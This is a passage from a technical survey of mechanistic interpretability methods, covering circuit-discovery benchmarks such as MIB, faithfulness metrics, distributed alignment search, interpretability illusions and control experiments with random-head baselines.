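In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46 to 343 percent, depending on the model and task.

The method trains a mask, but learns one ranking of components for all circuit sizes. Each training step picks a size at random, keeps the highest-ranked components, and blends the others towards their counterfactual states. It then adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference. Faithfulness is a rescaled logit difference, so the method trains directly for a high CPR, and its objective does not cap faithfulness at 1.

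A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' average faithfulness is more than five times the full model's. The CMD of the same circuits would have to be at least 4.6, several times worse than a random ranking's. On the public validation examples for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the CPR was 10.59. Circuits like these show how parts of GPT-2 small can produce an extreme preference for the right name, but they are poor descriptions of how the whole model arrives at its much milder preference.

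Arora and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so overshooting at some sizes can hide failures at others. Also, seven of the ten measured sizes are at or below 10 percent of the model, but that range makes up only a tenth of the area, while the range from 50 to 100 percent makes up half. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit includes the whole model.

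They therefore added a measure called compactness, which is how often a circuit still prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale that gives small circuits much more weight. The leaderboard's winning method did less well on this measure. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, its edge circuits scored 0.74, while those from integrated gradients scored 0.90. When the researchers trained the winning method more often on small circuits, its score rose to 0.96 and its CPR fell only slightly.

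Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches components in sets to account for their interactions. They used circuits of heads and MLP layers for all twelve combinations, on the public test sets. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from the area above 1. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, which gives average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92 respectively.

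Overshoot was only part of the explanation. Matryoshka Attribution's average faithfulness also rose at smaller circuit sizes, so it found better small circuits on this benchmark. Vaidyanathan and colleagues detected this with a third summary, the circuit recognition score, which caps faithfulness at 1 and gives equal weight to equal steps on a logarithmic scale of circuit size. In one of their examples, the first method recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the second recovered nothing until the circuit held about 1 percent of the heads and then overshot slightly. The second method did better on both CPR and CMD, but the first had the higher circuit recognition score, 0.76 to 0.59.

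They also measured what happens when the circuit itself is the part that changes. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour lost when they patch the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone, so it tests necessity. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. Across fifteen combinations of their own, limited to attention heads, the averages were:

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
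| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

In the worst case for Matryoshka Attribution, removing the circuit did slightly more harm to other tasks than to the circuit's own task. Each method does best on the test that resembles its training. In training, Matryoshka Attribution keeps a set of components and replaces the rest, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the set, as the kill test does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed kill and net along with their method, so its advantage there is unsurprising. The result on overshoot is more convincing because CMD is an MIB metric.

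### The ablation and the method change the circuit

Faithfulness depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit. Seth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. MIB keeps comparisons consistent by always using counterfactual states. Its rankings are therefore specific to that ablation, and a method that ranks below another on MIB might rank above it if the test used averages instead.

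The choice of ablation also affects the search for a circuit. In MIB's results, plain attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an edge with either its counterfactual state or its average, and the benchmark then tests both circuits in the same way. On indirect object identification, the CPR in GPT-2 small was 1.20 with counterfactual states and 0.29 with averages, while in Qwen-2.5 it was 0.26 with counterfactual states and 0.71 with averages. Counterfactual states gave better CMD scores in both models.

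The way researchers average over examples can change a circuit's score. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that language models use to grade text. When they added up the effects over all prompt pairs before dividing, a circuit of five edges seemed to recover 110 percent of one behaviour, because a few pairs with large gaps dominated the total. They removed this distortion by computing the recovery for each pair and taking the median.

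The same study shows that nearly identical methods can find substantially different circuits. It traced circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B for ten tasks, using two versions of attribution patching that differ only in how they compute gradients. Of all the edges that appeared in either method's top 200, an average of 42 percent appeared in both, so the two lists shared about 118 of their 200 edges. The overlap ranged from 20 to 60 percent across tasks, while chance would almost never produce an overlap above 6 percent. The overlap for components was somewhat higher, at 54 percent.

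In most cases, the two methods' circuits recovered the behaviour at similar sizes, so a faithfulness score would hardly distinguish them. ACDC, which tests edges one by one, overlapped with either method by only 2 to 5 percent of edges, although that comparison used just ten prompt pairs. Feldhus and colleagues think the model has several routes that can each support the behaviour. Part of the disagreement could also come from the cutoff, since edges with nearly equal scores can fall on different sides of rank 200. Under either explanation, a high score for one list of edges doesn't rule out that a different list would also score highly.

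*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites work in which several circuits with little overlap supported the same task. It also asks whether a model handles different examples of one task in different ways. If it does, a single circuit with a good average score may combine mechanisms that the model never uses together.

Arora and colleagues found that their method and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly and differed mainly on MLP layers.

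### Why a common test is still useful

MIB revealed most of these problems by holding everything else constant. Without a shared test, a researcher who tried exact edge patching on GPT-2 small would have seen a CMD of 0.02 and had no reason to expect 0.49 in another model. The benchmark also showed that plain attribution patching can do no better than a random ranking. Both had a CPR of 0.26 for indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, and using integrated gradients raised attribution patching's score to 1.63 on the same sentences.

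MIB's private test sets make it harder to tune a method to particular examples, and its random baseline shows when a seemingly good score is no better than random. MIB has also included a measure that penalizes overshoot from the start, so a paper that reports only CPR leaves out half of the benchmark. MIB uses the logit difference, which captures partial effects that a count of right answers would miss.

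Models with known circuits offer a more direct check, because researchers can compare the edges a method finds with the correct ones. The few such models are small and trained for this purpose, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight pairs of model and task to InterpBench and uses the larger collection to train a neural network that predicts circuits in models outside its training data. In preliminary tests, this network was competitive with methods that search each model from scratch.

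### What a score cannot show

A circuit score measures how much of a behaviour the selected parts support, but not what those parts pass to each other. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name mainly pass on its position, but the circuit could get the same score if they passed on the name instead. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks test where a circuit is but rarely test explanations of what its components do. It builds a benchmark for such explanations on top of InterpBench.

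The score also doesn't separate the different roles of attention. A circuit that keeps or replaces a whole head treats the head's queries, keys and values as one unit. Edge circuits can list the connections into a head's keys and values separately, but the whole circuit still gets one score. Suppose a later token needs the key at "Mary" to find the right position and the value there to copy the name. A circuit that includes both may score 1, but a researcher would still have to replace the keys and values separately to learn what each contributes. MIB's standard circuits also include or exclude a component at every word position at once, so they can't show which stretch of the KV cache matters.

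The last gap is that MIB takes the replacement states for each test input from one fixed counterfactual. This makes the scores comparable, but each score depends only on the differences between those two prompts. Suppose the prompt is "(2 + 3) × 4", whose answer is 20, and the counterfactual is "(1 + 3) × 4", whose answer is 16. Both the intermediate sum and the final answer differ, so a component that carries the sum and one that carries the answer could each help a circuit reach a faithfulness of 1. A second counterfactual, "(3 + 7) × 2", would distinguish them because its sum is 10 but its answer is still 20. Copying states from it would change only what the first component passes on.

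## Locating a named variable inside a vector

A researcher must guess that the model computes an intermediate value before choosing a counterfactual that changes that value but not the answer. In one family of methods, the researcher makes this guess by writing down an algorithm that would solve the task and picking one of its intermediate variables, then looks for where the model stores that variable. That place can be smaller than a head or a layer, such as a few directions within a single vector.

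### Testing an algorithm against a network

The second track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm is the one taught in schools, which adds the ones digits, sets a carry to 1 if the total is 10 or more and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The goal is to find the carry inside the model.

The test is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it has on another input and lets everything after it run as usual. Geiger and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher intervenes once in the algorithm and once in the network, where the intervention is a form of activation patching. In MIB's example, the recipient (which MIB calls the base) is 17 + 25, and the source (the counterfactual) is 30 + 47:

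| | Recipient | Source | Recipient with the source's carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 |
| Sum of the ones digits | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the tens digits and the carry | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

The network passes if copying its supposed carry from the source changes its answer from 42 to 32. If the answer stays at 42, the patch had no effect, and if it becomes 77, the patch copied the whole answer.

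An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always produce the same output. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of input pairs that match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(r,\,s) \in D} \big[\, N_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(r) = A_{X \leftarrow s}(r) \,\big]$$

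Here $D$ is a set of recipient-source pairs. $A_{X \leftarrow s}(r)$ is the algorithm's answer to $r$ when variable $X$ takes its value from $s$, and $N_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(r)$ is the network's answer when the part $\Pi$ of its internal state comes from $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Whether a score is good depends on the pairs. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and about half of those have the same carry, so a patch that does nothing passes on the ones that match. In the nonrandom half of the pairs, the tens digits stay the same and the carry always changes, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. The expected answer in that example is 82, which is also the answer to the source, 11 + 71, so a patch that copied the whole answer would pass. If all the nonrandom pairs are like this one, doing nothing scores about 25 percent and copying the whole answer scores about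 50 percent.

### Finding the right directions

Copying only some of the numbers in a vector can isolate a variable only if the model stores each variable in separate numbers. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, with the carry in their sum and something else in their difference. The recipient's state is (4, 2) and the source's is (1, 1). A patch that copies only the carry must change the recipient's sum from 6 to 2 and keep its difference at 2, which gives (2, 0). Copying the first number gives (1, 2) instead, copying the second gives (4, 1), and copying both gives (1, 1).

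Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to copy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the swap in three steps: rotate both vectors, exchange $k$ of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back. This is equivalent to

$$h' = h_r + R R^\top (h_s - h_r)$$

where $h_r$ and $h_s$ are the recipient's and source's vectors, and the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. In the example, $R$ is the single direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the vectors is (−3, −1), its part along that direction is (−2, −2), and adding this to (4, 2) gives (2, 0).

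The model's weights stay frozen during training. For each pair of inputs, DAS performs the swap, runs the rest of the model and adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The researcher normally chooses $k$ in advance, though a variant called Boundless DAS learns it.

MIB compares DAS with four simpler choices. One copies the whole vector. The other three learn a mask that selects some of the vector's individual numbers (which MIB calls neurons), principal components (the directions along which the model's vectors vary most) or sparse-autoencoder features. As Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) note in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, principal components, sparse-autoencoder features and DAS directions are all linear, meaning that a feature's value comes from projecting the vector onto a line. Of these, only DAS constructs its directions for the variable in question.

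### What MIB found

The table shows the IIA at the best layer, in percent:

| Variable | Model | Whole vector | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Position of the right option, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 68 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 91 |
| Position of the right option, easy science questions | Llama-3.1 | 72 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 84 |
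| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1 | 62 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 45 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 65 |
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 35 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 35 |

In the multiple-choice tasks, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The source prompt can differ from the recipient in both. Suppose the right option is fourth in the recipient and second in the source, and the source uses different letters. Copying the position should make the model answer with the recipient's second letter, while copying the answer letter should make it answer with the source's letter. Copying the whole vector is enough to transfer the answer letter, so the perfect scores in the first row are no evidence that DAS found a smaller part of the vector that carries it. DAS does much better than the other methods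 on the position in simple multiple choice.

For the cities, half the test prompts ask about the attribute the patch should change and half ask about another. Copying the country of Paris into another city's vector should change the model's answer about that city's country but not about its language. Copying the whole vector does badly because it changes the other attributes too.

Sparse-autoencoder features did no better overall than neurons, although researchers train autoencoders to separate concepts. DAS usually did best, which is unsurprising because its directions are trained on the same kind of test.

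Mueller and colleagues also applied these methods to the heads in GPT-2 small that turn attention away from the repeated name. When they copied only whole heads, the best results came from assigning the name's position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name itself to head 8.10. Using directions within the heads reduced the squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. The two variables are therefore partly separated by head, but directions within heads describe them better.

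The carry was the hardest to find. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1's 65 percent is higher than the expected score for either doing nothing or copying the whole answer. One difference between the models is that a number such as 47 is a single token in Llama-3.1, while each digit is a separate token in Gemma-2. The models may also not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that no set of directions captures.

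A later experiment with longer numbers also failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, at two stages of a model's training. It paired problems so that changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the expected answer only 1.6 percent of the time at one stage and 12.5 percent at the other. These figures aren't comparable with MIB's, because every pair here required the answer to change, so a patch that did nothing would score zero.

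### What a middling score can hide

An IIA of 65 percent could mean that the model stores the variable imprecisely, or that it stores a different one that often gives the same result. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the second possibility in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple facts about the input, each true half the time. Using DAS to look for the final answer, they found a candidate location in layer 7, at a position before the end of the input, with an IIA of about 78 percent.

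To see where the candidate worked, they linked two inputs whenever swapping the candidate's state succeeded in both directions, then looked for groups whose inputs were nearly all linked to each other. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, "A and B" was always true, so the answer was always true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them, which suggests the candidate carried C rather than the answer. If A, B and C are independent, a state that carries only C would pass about 81 percent of the swaps, close to the observed score.

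Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and DAS located it almost perfectly at a later position. A researcher relying on a single average would have reported a fairly good location for the wrong variable.

### Gains from non-linear maps

If a model stores the carry in a non-linear form, a more flexible map might find it. Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS in this way for the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task. Their first version added a small neural network during training, and a simpler version passed the features through one non-linear function. According to Arad and colleagues, the simpler version raised the best score in Llama-3.1 from 64 to 79 percent for a city's country, from 70 to 79 for its language, and from 83 to 89 for its continent. The version with the network did about as well on cities and raised the score for the position in simple multiple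 choice from 91 to 94.

For the carry, the simpler version scored 65 percent, the same as DAS, and the team didn't submit a result for the other version. The gains on cities don't necessarily mean that the model stores countries non-linearly, since the extra network was used only in training and may have helped training find better directions. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map can also learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

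### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a linear swap can mislead. The swap can activate a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's normal answers, and so make the model behave as if a variable had changed.

Suppose a state has two numbers, $p$ and $q$. The first is 1 when the right name is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every normal input, although a positive value would make the model answer "Mary". The source's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (−1, 0). Here is what each patch does:

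| What the patch copies | Patched state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | (1, 0) | none |
| $q$ | (−1, 0) | none |
| both numbers | (1, 0) | none |
| the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | changes to "Mary" |

The diagonal swap reads the difference in $p$ and writes half of it into $q$. DAS would favour this direction because it optimises for the change in the answer. One warning sign is that copying part of the vector changes the answer but copying all of it does not.

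In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions observed in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the swaps. Part of their argument is that a variable's true direction need not line up with what later layers read. Suppose a model stores the answer along the diagonal, with "Mary" at (1, 1) and "John" at (−1, −1), and the next layer reads only $q$. A diagonal swap also changes a number that the next layer ignores, but it describes the model correctly. Unlike in the first example, $q$ differs between normal inputs, and copying it alone changes the answer.

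The two sides disagree more about the definition than about practice. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, and they discuss what further evidence would show that the model uses a given subspace. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' examples have advanced the field.

### A carry that the model does not need

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to MIB's carry in *Parasite Features*. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. After rotating the vector, it can also stretch and skew two of the coordinates before the swap. With this change, the swap can read along one direction and write along another:

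$$h' = h_r + u \,\big(w \cdot (h_s - h_r)\big)$$

In DAS with a single direction, $u$ and $w$ are the same. When they differ, the swap can use a direction that only distinguishes the inputs to change the activation along an unrelated direction that controls the output.

The first demonstration of the problem used a rule that no English speaker follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The map yielded a "variable" with these effects in Pythia-1B, even though the model handles normal agreement well. The model represents gender and can produce plural verbs, and the map connected the two.

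The same kind of map also controlled the carry in Llama-3.1, where ordinary DAS had worked poorly. To find out what the map had learned, the researchers moved states to different points in the plane of its two learned coordinates. One diagonal separated inputs with a carry from those without, but moving states along it didn't change the answer. Moving them along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

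Removing the plane from the model's state reduced its addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. So the plane was sufficient to change the tens digit but hardly necessary for addition. The researchers acknowledge that later layers might have made up for the loss, but the plane's layout also suggests that addition hardly depends on it. Neither result rules out a real carry elsewhere in the model or in a non-linear form.

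Testing on new pairs of inputs didn't expose the problem, because the false carry worked on those too. *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can also find such combinations, though under stricter conditions, so restricting the map to rotations doesn't fully solve the problem.

### The non-linear alignment objection

A map without any restrictions can align a network with almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, under five assumptions:

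- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each state identifies its input. A swap combines one part from the recipient with another from the source, and the combination usually corresponds to no real input. The map can therefore turn it into any state that produces the algorithm's answer. Such a map is in effect a lookup table, and it exists whether or not the network computes the variable.

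In one experiment, a small network classified two pairs of objects as alike if both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the intermediate variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the variables are located. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference disappeared. Even in an untrained network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

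The researchers also tested the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable they looked for was whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Non-linear maps scored perfectly in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model.

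The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss variables that the model stores in another form, but a high score means little if non-linear maps are allowed. The paper also reports a limit to this problem. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, because it had learned something about particular names and not a general rule for their order.

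In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map gives control over the network's behaviour. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tested. A contrived map is unlikely to help with this, but one that follows how the network stores information might. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

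Their reply gives researchers a practical test, which is to try the map on new kinds of input as well as new pairs of the same kind. It doesn't show that linear maps are always the right choice, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks. As another control, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how models process grammar, trains a second DAS intervention on the same pairs with the labels reversed to see what else the map could have learned. If the second intervention works as well as the first, the success is better evidence of what the map can learn than of how the model works.

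### Fixing the variable or fixing the answer

DAS starts with a chosen variable and searches for its location. A single direction in Llama-3.1 has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and training sets them to produce the expected answer, so the controls are especially important. A grid of cache interventions instead starts with a chosen counterfactual answer and tests which kind of object can transmit it, such as the keys, the values or the entries for one stretch of text. It copies these objects unchanged, so no trained map can connect unrelated directions. But an object that transmits the answer may hold several variables, and copying it whole cannot separate them.

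## Choosing the source, the comparison components and the corruption

A patch may change the model's answer because of the computation under study, the answer word or the wording of the prompt, or simply because something in the model changed. To separate these explanations, researchers run control experiments in which they repeat the intervention with a different source run, different components or a different replacement state.

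### Controls on the source run

The clock-time head that passed on only broad information about the prompt came from a larger stress test. Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. He first switched off one head at a time and looked for heads whose loss damaged one kind of task much more than any other. He also screened factual questions as a sixth kind of task, and found a clearly selective group of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

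Quirke then copied states between prompts that call for opposite operations, for example from "which is largest?" into "which is smallest?" with the same candidate numbers. Several controls accompanied these patches:

- A same-computation source calls for the same operation as the recipient but in a different context. If it has as large an effect, the head is passing on context and not the operation.
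- A same-answer source leads to the same answer by a different operation. A similar effect here suggests that the head carries the answer.
- A same-prompt source is the recipient's own run, so any effect points to a faulty patch.
- A matched-random source is a random vector of the same size. If it works as well, the output reacts to any disturbance of that size.

Counterbalanced prompts serve a similar purpose for probes. Comparing an addition and a multiplication that both give 9 shows whether a direction in a head's state follows the operation or the answer. Some of the strongest directions Quirke found followed such surface features.

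Six single heads and two groups of five were necessary, decodable and reversible, meaning that restoring their own states at the prompt positions repaired most of the damage from switching them off. None of them transferred the operation. The single heads gave these results:

| Model and task | Damage repaired | Change in the source answer's probability after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, clock times | 82% | 3.4 times as high, but 3.8 times with a same-computation source |
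| Llama 3, digit properties | 100% | none |
| Llama 3, comparisons | 95% | 0.8 times as high |
| Llama 3, comparisons (another head) | 104% | almost none |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | none |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | about the same as with the controls |

Without controls, a researcher would have noticed the four failures in the middle of the table, because the patch had no effect or an effect in the wrong direction, but the first and last rows would have looked like successes.

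A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke also tried it on states known to carry a task. One was a function vector, an average direction computed from prompts with worked examples. Adding it to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent, but adding it to a prompt that explicitly called for the opposite task had no effect. The other state came from a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, which stored the operation in a compact state in one of three training runs. Intervening on that state overrode the prompt's operation 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the best random vector. Both successes involved the residual stream, so it is unclear whether the method would detect a head that can override an explicit instruction.

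### The same rule with different words

A same-computation source can also be the main test, if the claim is that a component carries a rule in a form that works for any words. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tests this with patterns of arbitrary words. After the example "cup river cup", "lamp tree" should be followed by "lamp" (the ABA rule), and after "cup river river", it should be followed by "tree" (ABB).

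Wessel studied heads that work out how the pattern continues. She copied their states from a run with ten examples into a run with only one. If both runs use the same words, the patch might simply supply the answer word. She therefore repeated the experiment with a shuffled-token source, which follows the same rule but shares no words with the recipient. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule, in percent:

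| Model | No patch | Source with the same words | Source with different words | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 17 | 71 | 54 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60 | 83 | 83 | 67 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 27 | 83 | 56 | 30 |

In Llama 3.1, the choice of words made no difference. In the other two models, the source with different words produced 69 and 52 percent of the full improvement, so part of what these heads carry depends on the words. The last column shows that patching random heads accounted for 7 of the about 23 points of improvement in Llama 3.1.

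In another experiment, the recipient contained no examples, only two words such as "lamp tree". Wessel patched the pattern heads together with the heads that fetch the answer word. In Gemma 2, a source with the ABA rule made the model repeat the first word 56 percent of the time, up from 1 percent. A source with the ABB rule made it repeat the second word 73 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. Since the recipient was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the source.

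Wessel's results are consistent with Quirke's. Wessel's recipient prompts had one example or none, so the patch supplied information that was weak or missing, while Quirke's named an operation that the patch had to override. Quirke's function vector likewise worked on an open prompt and failed on an explicit one.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used a similar control for word problems. They copied head states from runs in which a small Qwen model reasoned step by step into runs in which it answered immediately. States from the same problem moved the output closest to the step-by-step run's output. States from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random numbers did not reproduce the improvement. Some of what the heads carry therefore seems reusable across problems, although the test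 covered only 32 problems.

### Comparing the selected heads with other heads

Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so a researcher needs to know how much damage removing other parts would do. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined this in GPT-2 small with a copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth.

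Huang began with existing code that turned out not to remove single heads. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies the list by a matrix. To remove the first head, the code would have to set the first 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. It did so afterwards, which removed a slice of the combined output of all 12 heads. Huang calls this a projection-level confound, after the projection matrix that mixes the heads. Across all 144 heads, the scores from zeroing before and after the multiplication had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

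The choice of metric caused another problem. Huang wanted to know whether the heads mattered more for copying than for simple addition, but GPT-2 small got none of the additions right. Addition accuracy could not fall any further, so any head whose disruption harmed copying would have seemed perfectly specific to it (a floor effect). Copying accuracy was 99.5 percent, and at that level disrupting a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

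Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Removing a random head lowered it by 0.029 nats. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, so he also compared the five with random heads from the same layers. Removing one of these lowered the log-probability by 0.051 nats.

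To judge such a difference, a researcher draws many random sets and counts how many do at least as well as the selected one:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of random sets and $k$ is the number that match or beat the selected set. None of Huang's 1,000 random sets did, so $p$ was 0.001, which is strong evidence that the selected heads mattered for copying.

To test whether the selected heads mattered for copying in particular, Huang subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying. The heads scored 0.139 nats, which implies that removing one of them also damaged addition by about 0.27 nats. Random sets averaged 0.011, but the middle 90 percent of them ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, so 0.139 is not unusual ($p$ = 0.078). A rerun with 500 examples per task gave only 0.056 nats ($p$ = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the same procedure gave 0.492 nats ($p$ =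 0.001), so the test can detect specificity. But addition is a weak choice of second task because GPT-2 small can't do it, so the result shows that the heads also affect other text, but not that they support another skill.

Whole circuits have the same problem. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used attribution methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models and removed each circuit in turn. On five of the six tasks, removing the task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of each. They then compared it with the other tasks' circuits:

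$$\text{specificity gap} = \text{drop from own circuit} - \text{average drop from other tasks' circuits}$$

The gap in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 points with RelP. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so comparing them with a random set was too easy a test. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied greatly between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits.

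### When the choice of random heads changes the verdict

Researchers can match random heads to the selected ones in several respects, and the choice of which respects to match can change the conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied models that answer questions about images. They used 12 versions of a procedure that ranks heads by how much each attends to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 heads from each version.

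They tested whether each set of heads was necessary by stopping the heads from attending to the image and measuring how far the right answer's probability fell. They tested steering by forcing the heads to attend to one region and measuring whether the answer changed to match. They compared every set with two kinds of random set. Both kinds had the same number of heads in each layer as the original set, and the second also matched how much each head normally attends to images.

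In the steering test, none of the 12 sets stood out from its layer-matched random sets (the lowest $p$ was 0.14), but four of them beat all 20 of their attention-matched sets. A researcher who had used only the attention-matched sets would have reported four successes. The closer match surprisingly made success easier, probably because steering scores vary so widely. Single layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. With 20 random sets, $p$ also cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to be significant after correcting for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies each used a single random set, whose score could have fallen anywhere in such a range.

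The necessity results barely depended on the kind of random set. Seven of the 12 selected sets beat all their random sets of both kinds, and an eighth beat all its attention-matched sets but not all its layer-matched ones. For the two strongest sets, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched random sets. Blocking image attention in the selected heads lowered the right answer's probability by about 0.12, while blocking it in the random heads lowered it by almost nothing. This gave $p$ = 1/251, which is still just below 0.05 when multiplied by 12. To check for general damage, they also blocked image attention in whole layers and in random sets of up to 400 heads, which scored at most 0.025.

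Dura and colleagues show how a baseline can fail to be neutral. The model solved 66 percent of the problems when it reasoned step by step. It solved none after the researchers ablated one of the sets of heads they had selected, and 38 percent after they ablated the same number of random heads. They also ablated two versions of a third group, heads chosen because the output responded most to random numbers inserted there, and the model then solved 13 and 28 percent. Because these heads are unusually sensitive to any disturbance, comparing the selected heads only with this group would understate how much the selected heads differ from ordinary ones.

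### What to put in the component's place

The replacement state determines which information the later layers lose. Suppose a model is computing 6 + 7 and one component holds two facts, that the problem is an addition and that the total is 13.

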